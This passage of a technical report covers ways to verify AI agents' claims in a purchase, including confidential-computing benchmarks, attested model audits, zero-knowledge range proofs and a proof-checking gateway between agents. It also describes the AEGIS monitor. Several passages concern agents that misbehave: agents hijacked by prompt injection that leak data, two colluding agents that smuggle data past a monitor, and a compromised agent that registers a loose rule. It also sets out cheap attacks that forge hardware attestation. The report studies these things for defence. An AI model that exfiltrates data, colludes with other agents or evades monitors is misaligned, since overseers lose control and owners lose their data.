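The best recent figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They ran the same workloads on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput when answering requests by about 1% to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% on standard software as shipped. Performance fell by 10% to 13% when training a model on all eight GPUs.

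The GPUs calculated at full speed in both modes. The delay came from communication, because each command from the processor took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In one synthetic test, producing a token (a word or part of one) took about 181 commands, and this step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid combined the commands into a single package, the step took 4% longer than without encryption.

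Companies renting a single older GPU can expect a larger slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google's cloud. The smaller model generated 17.7% more tokens per second in ordinary mode than in confidential mode, and the larger one 21.1% more. In confidential mode, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive for the smaller model and 27.8% longer for the larger. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, rather than about 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

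Bodea and colleagues, however, found a difference of less than 3% on an H100 that received one request a second. A supplier's agent that negotiates with a few buyers at a time could probably tolerate any of these overheads. They matter more to a company that serves models to millions of people, because it would need more GPUs for the same traffic.

### Attesting a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a test score to an attested model's hash, to give the buyer some idea of how good the model is. Developers do not want to share their weights with auditors, who in turn want to keep their test questions private because a developer could train the model on them. A TEE can receive both the weights and the questions in encrypted form.

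1. The developer may first have a TEE compress the model, so that it fits the hardware used for testing. The TEE attests that the compressed version came from the original.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a report that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score.
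3. When a customer later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the attested one. Otherwise it returns the answer with a report linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

Step 3 also catches honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version of a model after the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an enclave without a GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, which is no longer necessary with the confidential GPUs described above.

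The prototype tested a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on the GPU. Two versions can score differently even if an attestation shows that one came from the other, so a buyer should ask which version the auditor tested and which will answer its queries. The supplier's system prompt may also change the model's behaviour, and an audit of the model alone does not cover the prompt.

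Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the idea to other stages of a model's life, including training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and whole conversations. They used an Intel confidential virtual machine with an H100. For a test, the report contains hashes of the model M, its tokenizer T (the component that splits text into tokens), the test data D and the score s, along with the GPU's attestation. It asserts that

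s = Eval(M, T, D)

where Eval is the attested testing program. A buyer can link such reports through the hashes they share. One might show that the supplier fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, another that the resulting model earned a certain score, and another that the same model wrote the quote. For a conversation, the report covers the latest question, the answer and all the earlier exchanges. By this definition the question and the history make up everything the model read. If the supplier secretly added instructions to the buyer's question, the buyer would get a different hash when it recomputed the value.

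Large datasets present a difficulty. They may not fit in the TEE's protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, often in random order. The machine's owner could change a record after the program had hashed the file but before it used that record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it reads it, together with the record's position, and multiplies the results:

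h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod p

Here dᵢ is the record at position i and p is a large prime number. Since the order of multiplication does not matter, the program can read the records in any order and get the same value. If the owner swaps two records on the disk, their positions no longer match and the value changes.

These measurements add to the overhead of confidential computing itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, they lengthened a standard knowledge test from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes in the slower of two set-ups, and a session of 50 questions from 227 to 256 seconds. Attestation tripled the time for a single-prompt run from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because hashing took 27 seconds. A service could avoid most of this delay by hashing the model once and keeping the result in protected memory, as Omega does.

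A score reflects only what the test measures, and no fixed set of questions can establish that a model is safe in general. A buyer worried about its drawings would want a test in which strangers try to talk the agent into revealing a customer's files. None of the benchmarks in either set of experiments measures that.

### Attesting actions instead of code

An agent whose software passes every check can still be hijacked by prompt injection. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed to address this problem on scientific computing clusters, where many users' agents share disks and machines. An agent there inherits its user's permissions, so a hijacked agent can read confidential data and send it out in encrypted requests to its language model without breaking any access rule.

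AEGIS starts from a profile of what the agent's task requires: which files it may read, which servers it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the evidence with the profile. The response to a violation ranges from slowing the agent down to ending its job and revoking its credentials.

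Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. It raised no alarms in a separate test with 42 legitimate actions. Each of the cooperating agents looked harmless on its own, so to catch them AEGIS had to link one agent's write to a location with the other's read from it soon afterwards.

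Detection within half a second can still be too late. The staged attacks had sent only 50 to 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them, but a fast connection could carry a whole drawing in that time. An agent can also do harm without violating its profile if the profile permits too much.

The more basic obstacle for the pump buyer is that the supplier would produce the evidence. AEGIS signs its reports in software, and its design assumes that the kernel, the monitor and the people who run the cluster are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a university watching over agents on its own machines. In the purchase, however, the supplier would run the monitor and could alter it or feed it false records. The buyer would have reason to believe the reports only if a TEE measured both the monitor and the kernel beneath it.

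## How attestation can be forged

In the purchase, the supplier owns the server that its agent runs on, so its staff can open the case and fit a device inside without the buyer knowing. Chip makers built server TEEs mainly for companies that rent machines in a data centre and want protection from the cloud provider's software and from remote attackers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, describes a design that treats the software managing the machine as hostile but relies on whoever physically hosts the hardware not to attack it. In a cloud, one company usually fills both roles, so customers trust its physical security but not its software.

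*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking proprietary software, recommends that a neutral third party host the TEE, because a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the machine. This concern applies to a supplier that attests from its own server room, and to a buyer whose machine receives the supplier's process records.

### Attacks through the memory modules

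A server keeps most of its working data in plug-in memory modules beside the processor. A TEE encrypts what it stores there, so a thief who removes a module learns little. But current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value under a given key, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats. The encryption also lacks a freshness check, so the processor cannot detect when it reads back old data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers, which offered stronger protection for up to 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover as much as a terabyte.

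The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, makes a memory module appear larger than it is. Two addresses then lead to the same place in memory, and the attacker can reach protected data through the extra one. SecurityWeek puts the equipment at $10. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an administrator could also carry out the attack without physical access if the machine's memory modules leave their settings unlocked. AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

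Battering RAM bypasses that check with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The board, which cost $50 to build, behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses afterwards.

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that only observe memory traffic. Because the encryption is deterministic, they can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original ones, which can be enough to recover a signing key. Earlier work estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, which is hard for a remote criminal but not for the server's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

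*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that exploits the missing freshness check. A board makes writes to memory disappear, so that a protected program goes on using old data. It works at full speed with DDR5, the newer type of server memory, while earlier DDR5 equipment slowed the memory down and was easier to notice. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a board costing under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

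| Attack | Processors affected | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Access to protected memory | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory; on Intel, also a route to attestation keys | Out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon | A route to attestation keys | Out of scope |
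| TEE.fail | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel's certification key for a processor; on AMD, an application's key | Out of scope |
| DDRop | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | On Intel, control of protected machines and forged reports; less on AMD | Out of scope |

### What a stolen signing key allows

If the supplier reads the memory of the server that handles the drawings, it gets the drawings and any other secrets there, but it has to attack each other server separately. If it has a signing key, it can use any computer to produce attestation reports for software that never ran.

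Intel certifies a key for each processor. That key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's key from a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. They then made their own signing keys and certified them with the extracted key, so they could sign any report they liked.

All the pump buyer's checks would pass, even though the drawings would go to an ordinary server that keeps a copy. The signature leads back to Intel's real root key. The forger copies the nonce from the buyer's request and gives the known hash of the approved software as the measurement. The binding to the connection also matches, because the forger computes it from the keys of its own connection.

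The supplier could buy one machine, extract its key and use that key with every buyer until somebody noticed. It would not have to tamper with the server it uses for customers.

Forged processor reports can also undermine attested GPUs. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran workloads without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

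On AMD servers, a separate security processor signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key that ordinary encryption software was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report extracting the processor's signing key. Although this result is narrower, if the recovered key identified the supplier's agent, a thief could use it to impersonate that agent.

Compromising one machine can also expose many others. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside Intel TEEs, shared one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. Chuang and colleagues took a key from one of those machines and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

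### Attacks by the software that runs the server

Some attacks require only administrator control, which a cloud provider has over the machines it rents out and the supplier has over its own machines.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. Because the host interferes after launch, the launch measurement remains correct. The attack could recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw 4.6 out of 10 and had released updates for most affected processors before the disclosure.

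Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, is an attack on AMD processors that begins while the server is starting. Malicious firmware prevents the processor from setting up the table that controls access to protected memory, yet the processor reports success. The attacker can then read and change that memory, and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* gives its success rate as 100%. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD issued patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5.

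A host may also learn secrets by observing side effects of a running program, such as its timing, without breaking into the TEE. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of these side channels on Intel's TDX, notes that most deployments exclude them from their threat model. Application developers then have to prevent the leaks, often without practical tools for finding them.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the mechanism that lets a verifier confirm a firmware update. AMD's processors derive their signing keys from a secret seed s in the chip and from the firmware's version number v. In simplified form, the value available to version v is

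k(v) = s after 255 − v rounds of hashing

Anyone who holds k(20) can hash it once to get k(19) but can't compute k(21) from it, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't sign reports as newer firmware. But anyone who holds s can compute the value for every version.

Shen and Qin used software alone to extract s from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must be able to install old firmware, which can be done through a server's remote management controller. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This reply offers a buyer little reassurance, because AMD designed versioned keys to stay secure even after an attacker had broken old firmware.

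### Firmware updates and revocation

Updates can fix flaws in firmware and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, and AMD used them against BadRAM, StackWarp and Fabricked. The buyer can check for some of these fixes in the attestation report. For BadRAM, one bit shows that the startup check found no duplicate addresses. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version for each product, which is 29 for the EPYC 7003 series. However, that series is Milan, so a supplier that had extracted the seed could sign a report for version 29 whatever its server was running.

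The interposer attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the processor's memory encryption circuits. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change those circuits. AMD stated in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, since both fall outside its threat model. Intel took the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM and maintained it in *TEE.fail* (2025), but it points to an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeons that gives some protection against redirected addresses.

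These positions match the limits both companies had already published. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator.

A chip maker can also revoke a certificate, so that verifiers reject anything signed with the corresponding key, but it must first know which key has leaked. A supplier that secretly extracted a key from its own server would tell nobody, and its forged reports would look genuine. Moving to a newer version's key does not help on Milan, since the stolen seed also yields that key. The buyer would have to reject the individual processor, if the buyer could identify it, or refuse Milan altogether.

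### Proof that the machine is in a data centre

If a TEE can't withstand attacks by its owner, the buyer can ask for evidence that the machine is somewhere the supplier can't physically reach. An ordinary attestation report doesn't say where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate and so vouches that the machine is in its data centre.

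The buyer's agent sends a nonce, receives both reports and compares their overlapping measurements of the same boot. If the supplier ran its agent on a server in its own office but sent a TPM report from a rented cloud machine, the measurements would normally differ.

A supplier that rents a whole server and installs its own management software can cheat in more ways, for example by making two machines produce matching measurements. In that case, the design locks the TPM's signing key to the approved host software and puts a hash of the public key in the TEE's report. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel's TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks the runtime measurements the method needs.

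Hosting the machine in a data centre makes all five memory attacks much harder for the supplier, who can no longer fit anything to it. It does not stop the provider's administrators from exploiting an unpatched flaw such as Fabricked, and the buyer must also trust the provider not to tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from an attack than it could gain. That argument is persuasive when only the drawings of one pump are at stake, but less so if a government orders the provider to cooperate.

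Their security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signatures. A supplier with a key from another server could forge them, so the buyer should check that the report comes from a processor known to be in the data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest lists of approved processors, which several blockchain projects are already adopting.

### Several makers' chips and tamper-evident hardware

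Requiring reports from two chip makers makes a result harder to falsify but data easier to steal. Suppose the supplier runs its agent on both an Intel and an AMD server, and the buyer accepts a result only if both produce it. The supplier would have to defeat both TEEs to falsify the result, but only one to steal the drawings, because both servers hold a copy. The two defences are also not fully independent, because both makers' server TEEs lack a freshness check, and DDRop exploits that gap.

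Tamper-evident hardware is a more direct defence against the interposers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside party certify the location and that sensors detect anyone opening the machine, and cites Apple as an example. The buyer would then have to trust the certifier's inspections and the sensors. A supplier that keeps the machine on its own premises would have plenty of time to look for a way past them.

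A more lasting remedy is a processor that encrypts memory differently on every write and detects old data. Intel's TEE for personal computers varied its encryption this way, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted this class of attack. Doing the same for a server's much larger memory needs new hardware and, according to Chuang and colleagues, more research.

### Chip makers in rival states

All these remedies still rely on the chip maker, and Rezabek and colleagues exclude malicious microcode and fraudulent certificates from their analysis. A chip maker, or a government able to compel it, could certify a signing key that was never inside a chip. Without touching a server, the key's holder could then forge reports as Chuang and colleagues did. The published attacks did not work this way, but a verifier that accepts the maker's root key would have no technical way to detect the fraud.

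This worries even close allies of the United States, where Intel and AMD are based. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers and the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, question whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

The problem is worse if the pump manufacturer is American and the supplier Chinese. The buyer's agent might run on Intel hardware and the supplier's on chips from Hygon, a Chinese maker. Each firm would check the other's evidence against a root key held by a company that the other side's government could pressure. If both used Intel, the supplier would depend on an American company both to protect its own records and to vouch for the buyer's software. Hosting both agents in a neutral country would make physical tampering harder, but the chips would still come from one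 of these makers.

The two firms could look for a certifier that both governments accept. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the United States, the European Union and China are developing fundamentally incompatible rules for AI, which would make it harder to agree on one. Without a shared certifier, each firm can send only what it is willing to let the other's government see, or ask for evidence that does not depend on a trusted chip.

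## Proving that private data meets a rule without revealing it

A buyer can check a zero-knowledge proof by calculation alone, without relying on a trusted chip. The supplier could use one to support its promise about the pump housings. Suppose the buyer lets the main bore deviate from the drawing by up to 12 micrometres, and the largest deviation in the supplier's last batch was 5. The supplier wants to show that it met the limit without revealing by how much, because a buyer that knew the actual figure might demand a tighter tolerance at the same price.

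### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof.

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

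A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how all three can hold at once. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a version small enough to check by hand. The prover has a secret number x = 7 and has published y = 2^7 mod 23 = 13, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. It must show that it knows x.

1. The prover picks a random number w = 3 and sends a = 2^3 mod 23 = 8.
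2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = w + ex mod 11 = 38 mod 11 = 5. (It can reduce the sum mod 11 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The verifier checks that 2^z = a × y^e mod 23. Both sides equal 9, so it accepts.

An honest prover always passes, because 2^(w+ex) equals 2^w × (2^x)^e. A prover that doesn't know x can pass only if it correctly guesses e in advance, picks any z, and sends an a calculated to fit. With 11 possible challenges this works one time in 11, but real systems have so many that the chance is negligible.

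The same trick explains why the verifier learns nothing about x. Even without knowing x, anyone can choose e and z first and produce a record that looks exactly like a genuine exchange, so such a record can't contain information about x.

Practical systems use the Fiat–Shamir method so that an agent can send a proof in one message instead of waiting for a challenge. The prover computes the challenge itself as a hash of the statement and everything it has sent so far. It cannot choose the challenge before fixing its first message, a, because the hash depends on a. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the prover.

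### A proof that a number is within a limit

The supplier starts by committing to its number v = 5. The hash commitment described earlier would fix the number, but nobody can do arithmetic on a hash. The supplier instead uses a Pedersen commitment:

C = vG + rH

Here r is a random secret number, and G and H are public elements of a group, in practice points on an elliptic curve. H no longer stands for a hash function. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody should know the number h for which H = hG.

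The commitment hides v perfectly. Every other value v′ has some r′ that gives the same C, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell from C that v is 5. The commitment also binds the supplier to v, provided that h is infeasible to find, because a supplier who could open C both as (v, r) and as (v′, r′) could calculate h = (v − v′)/(r′ − r).

The buyer knows the limit, cap = 12, and can compute another commitment from C without any help:

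D = cap·G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

D is a commitment to cap − v, the supplier's margin. The buyer knows neither v nor the margin, but it knows that they add up to 12. The supplier now only has to prove that neither is negative.

Numbers in the group wrap around like hours on a clock, so in a group of q elements, −1 is the same as q − 1, which is positive. The supplier therefore proves that both v and cap − v lie in the range from 0 to 2^n − 1, where 2^n is far smaller than q. With n = 4, the range is 0 to 15.

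| | v | v in binary | cap − v | cap − v in binary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 5 | 0101 | 7 | 0111 | Both fit in four bits |
| Over the limit | 13 | 1101 | −1 | None | No valid proof |
| Negative number | −3 | None | 15 | 1111 | No valid proof |

When v = 13, the margin is −1, which is q − 1 in the group. In the group that Gopalakrishna uses, that number has 76 digits, so it cannot fit in four bits. The buyer also needs a range proof for v. Without it, a supplier could commit to the meaningless deviation −3, as in the last row, and pass, because 12 − (−3) = 15, which fits in four bits.

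The simplest range proof commits to each bit separately. For v = 5, the supplier makes commitments C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₃ to the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0, starting with the smallest, so that

C = C₀ + 2C₁ + 4C₂ + 8C₃

The supplier must also show that each bit commitment holds a 0 or a 1. A commitment to 0 is a multiple of H, and a commitment to 1 is a multiple of H once G is subtracted. The supplier gives a Schnorr proof of the true case and fakes one for the false case by choosing that proof's challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to the hash, so the supplier can fake one proof but not both. The buyer can't tell which proof is fake, so it doesn't learn the bit.

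This method makes long proofs. Bulletproofs are a more compact type of range proof. For an n-bit number, each proof contains 2·log₂(n) + 9 values of 32 bytes each, so doubling the number of bits adds only 64 bytes.

The buyer could use the same method to show that its budget is large enough. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must prove it is authorised to spend up to a certain amount without revealing its full budget to the vendor's agent. For a minimum m, the vendor's agent computes C − m·G, and the buyer's agent proves that the hidden number, its budget minus m, is not negative.

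### A working gateway between agents

Gopalakrishna built these proofs into a gateway between agents and published the results in August 2026. The test case is a trading firm that limits a client's order to $10 million. One agent prepares an order for $7.35 million, and a risk agent must approve it without seeing the amount.

1. The gateway issues a nonce and a description of the request, including the order's reference, the rule's version and the names of both agents.
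2. A small program beside the client data reads the amount, commits to it and makes the proof.
3. The gateway looks up the rule, computes cap·G − C and checks the proof.
4. It records the commitment and a hash of the proof in a log. The risk agent receives the answer "ALLOW" and a reference to the log entry.

The gateway contains no language model, so a malicious message can't manipulate it into accepting the order. Someone who hijacks the trading agent can make it claim that the order is within the limit, but can't make it produce a valid proof if that claim is false.

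The rule's limit is a billion cents, which fits in 32 bits. A 32-bit Bulletproofs proof was 608 bytes, and the gateway's single virtual processor took 6.2 milliseconds to make it and 1.0 to check it. With the bit-by-bit method, the proof was 28.3 kilobytes and took 749 milliseconds to make and 766 to check.

In Gopalakrishna's summary, the figures for the 608-byte proof apply to the whole limit check, but in the detailed measurements they apply to a single range statement. A limit check needs two range statements, so the full proof may take closer to 12 milliseconds to create and 2 milliseconds to verify. That is still negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to write a reply.

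A prover can also combine several statements in one proof. A single proof covering sixteen 64-bit numbers was 928 bytes long, compared with 10,752 bytes for sixteen separate proofs, and took about half as long to check, although making it took about 173 milliseconds. A supplier could use one such proof to cover sixteen dimensions of the housing.

The gateway rejected a proof after Gopalakrishna changed a single bit or swapped two of its commitments. The normal software could not produce a proof for an order of 12.5 million, because the order's margin was −2.5 million. Gopalakrishna also imitated a dishonest prover by trying to pass off a 2 as a bit, and all 2,000 forgery attempts failed. Gopalakrishna says these tests check the implementation but do not prove security, which rests on the mathematics.

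Further tests sent orders through both MCP and A2A. Neither protocol has a place for such proofs, so Gopalakrishna added a field for them. The gateway refused orders with no proof, an altered proof, or a proof made for another order. These refusals protect the firm only if orders have no other way to reach the market.

Gopalakrishna designed the gateway mainly for agents inside one company, where the company can run it for all of them. In the purchase, the buyer could run the checks itself because they need only public information.

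A year earlier, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) proposed in *The Aegis Protocol* that agents prove they follow a policy, as one layer of a security system that also covers identity and encryption. In their example, an agent proves that its clearance, from 1 to 4, is at least as high as the classification of the data it wants to log. They planned to use Halo2, a proof system for general computations, not just ranges.

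The researchers evaluated Aegis only in a simulation of up to 1,000 agents. After trouble building one of the cryptographic libraries, they drew each proof time at random from a distribution with a median set to about 2.79 seconds, to match published benchmarks. The reported median of 2.79 seconds therefore reflects this setting and is not a measurement.

None of the 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never adapted to the system's responses, and the simulation did not run the proof system that was supposed to stop them. The gateway's results are stronger evidence because they come from running code. Its speed advantage over Aegis is harder to interpret, since a range proof is much simpler than a proof of a general computation.

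### Why a proof must name its request

A valid proof is a file, so anyone who obtains a copy can send it again. A proof that shows only that "the committed number is at most 12" would still pass if it were sent next year, for another batch or by another firm. The prover therefore includes the details of the request in the hash that produces the challenge. If anyone later changes a detail, the verifier computes a different challenge and the check fails.

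| Detail in the hash | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The supplier sends March's proof again in June |
| Action | A proof about batch 41 gets batch 42 accepted |
| Rule's version | A proof made for an old 20-micrometre limit passes after the buyer tightens it to 12 |
| Prover | A rival copies the proof and presents it as its own |
| Verifier | A proof made for one customer passes with another |

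In the gateway tests, replays with a different nonce, order and rule version all failed. *Privacy-Preserving Compliance on Public Ledgers via Selective Disclosure Authorization Schemes* (2026) simulates the theft of a proof on a blockchain, where everyone can see it. A second wallet copies a valid proof from a transaction and submits it from its own address. Tying the proof to its sender is meant to prevent this and adds little computation.

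The nonce has to be part of what the proof establishes, and the verifier has to remember which nonces it has already accepted. If the nonce is only sent alongside the proof, an attacker could attach a fresh nonce to an old proof, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) point out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*.

Their own prototype shows that these bindings are easy to leave out. It ties each proof to an agent, a plan, a nonce and a time, but not yet to the rule's version or the circumstances of the request. Making a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking one took 309, including the time to start the software.

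Even a proof with every detail in place covers only the request that the prover committed to. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that the proof does not show that the agent then carried out that same request. The supplier could prove that batch 42 is within tolerance and then ship batch 43. Evidence of what happened has to come from elsewhere, such as attestation of the program that acts or a serial number on the part.

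### Who writes the rule

A supplier that could write its own rule could always pass by setting a loose limit, such as 1,000 micrometres, and truthfully proving that it complied. In the gateway, a compromised agent could do the same by registering a limit of 2^31 cents, about 21 million dollars. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna keeps the rules in a registry that accepts only rules signed with a key held by the firm's governance team. The gateway checks the signature again each time it reads a rule. It rejected both an unsigned rule and one signed with the wrong key.

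The buyer also should not be able to ask whatever it likes. Each proof reveals only whether one statement is true, but the buyer can combine the answers. If it could choose the limit, it could ask whether the deviation is at most 7 (yes), at most 3 (no), at most 5 (yes) and at most 4 (no), and would know that it is 5. A refusal would reveal as much as an answer. For a 32-bit number, 32 questions are enough. The two firms would do better to agree on the limit in advance or take it from a published standard, and the supplier's agent should refuse to prove anything else.

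Even with zero-knowledge proofs, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which rule an agent invoked, when and how often. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of order-limit checks reveals that a firm is trading. In the purchase, a rival that saw a run of tolerance proofs could guess that the supplier was about to win a contract. Adapala and Alugubelly list the related risk that an observer might link several proofs to the same agent. Sending dummy requests or grouping real ones could make the pattern harder to detect, but Gopalakrishna did not test either.

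### A valid proof about a false number

The most serious weakness is that the proof applies to the committed number, which may not be the true one. If the largest deviation was 19 micrometres, the supplier can commit to 5 and give a valid proof that 5 is at most 12. A better proof system would not help, because the statement being proved is true. Gopalakrishna considers this a greater obstacle than the resources that proofs require, and describes three remedies.

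**Signed data.** The source of the number can sign it. A measuring machine might sign a commitment to each reading, and the supplier would then prove that the committed number is within the limit. The agent still sees the number but can no longer change it. The buyer has to trust whoever controls the signing key, so a signature from an independent laboratory is much more trustworthy than one from a machine the supplier configures.

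Gopalakrishna prefers to put the proving program next to the database, so that the agent never handles the private number, and to have the database sign the commitment. This is a good defence inside one company, where the usual worry is that someone has hijacked an agent but not the database. It protects the pump buyer much less, because the supplier owns the agent, the prover and the database.

**Proof tied to attestation.** The prover can run in a TEE, which attests that a known program read the number from the database. Simply sending the attestation along with the proof would leave a gap, because a cheat could combine a genuine attestation from one run with a proof from another. Gopalakrishna closes the gap by tying each to the other. The prover first computes the commitment C and requests an attestation with this value in the report data:

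SHA-384(C, rule, version, nonce, action)

The attestation is now valid only for this commitment and request. The prover then includes a hash of the attestation when calculating the proof's challenge, so the proof is valid only with this attestation. Both use the same nonce, so nobody can combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. The registry also holds the proving program's expected measurement as a signed rule, so a compromised agent cannot substitute another program.

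Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a mock attestation authority, whose root key anyone could derive. The tests show that the software carries out the checks in the right order and rejects mismatches, but not that it would resist an attacker on real hardware. They also revealed that, in an early version, the prover always included an attestation but the gateway expected one only for certain rules, so every proof without such a rule failed. Two firms that adopted the system at different speeds could run into similar failures.

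Real hardware would add overhead that nobody has quantified yet. A 608-byte message would grow to several kilobytes, and each new version of the prover would need a new expected measurement. The TEE also receives its data through the host computer, which the supplier controls, so it would have to open its own encrypted connection to the database. The measured software would need a built-in way to recognise the right database. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not built it.

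This remedy also requires trusting the chip again. A supplier that had used one of the memory attacks to extract a signing key could falsely attest that the approved program had read a 5, even if no program had read any data.

None of the remedies checks whether the database is right. If a technician enters 5 instead of 19, all three will pass on the 5. The commitment helps to catch the error afterwards, because the supplier cannot later claim to have relied on a different value. The buyer could require in the contract that the supplier open its commitments to an auditor, who would compare them with the measuring machine's log or with the delivered parts.

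### Faulty code and weakened curves

Software can implement a mathematically sound proof system incorrectly. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a critical bug that their AI auditing tool found in OpenVM, which produces proofs that a program ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries checks an equation that many cryptographic schemes use. It accepted a value from the prover without testing it properly, so a malicious prover could make any such equation appear true. The main proof system was sound, but applications that used the library could have accepted false proofs until OpenVM fixed it.

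The mathematics rests on an assumption, which in Bulletproofs is that nobody can find h. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive government networks to move to new cryptography immediately. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's list of algorithms that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Gopalakrishna's gateway uses a group built on one of these curves, Curve25519.

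Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already favoured the algorithms that the new advisory permits. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

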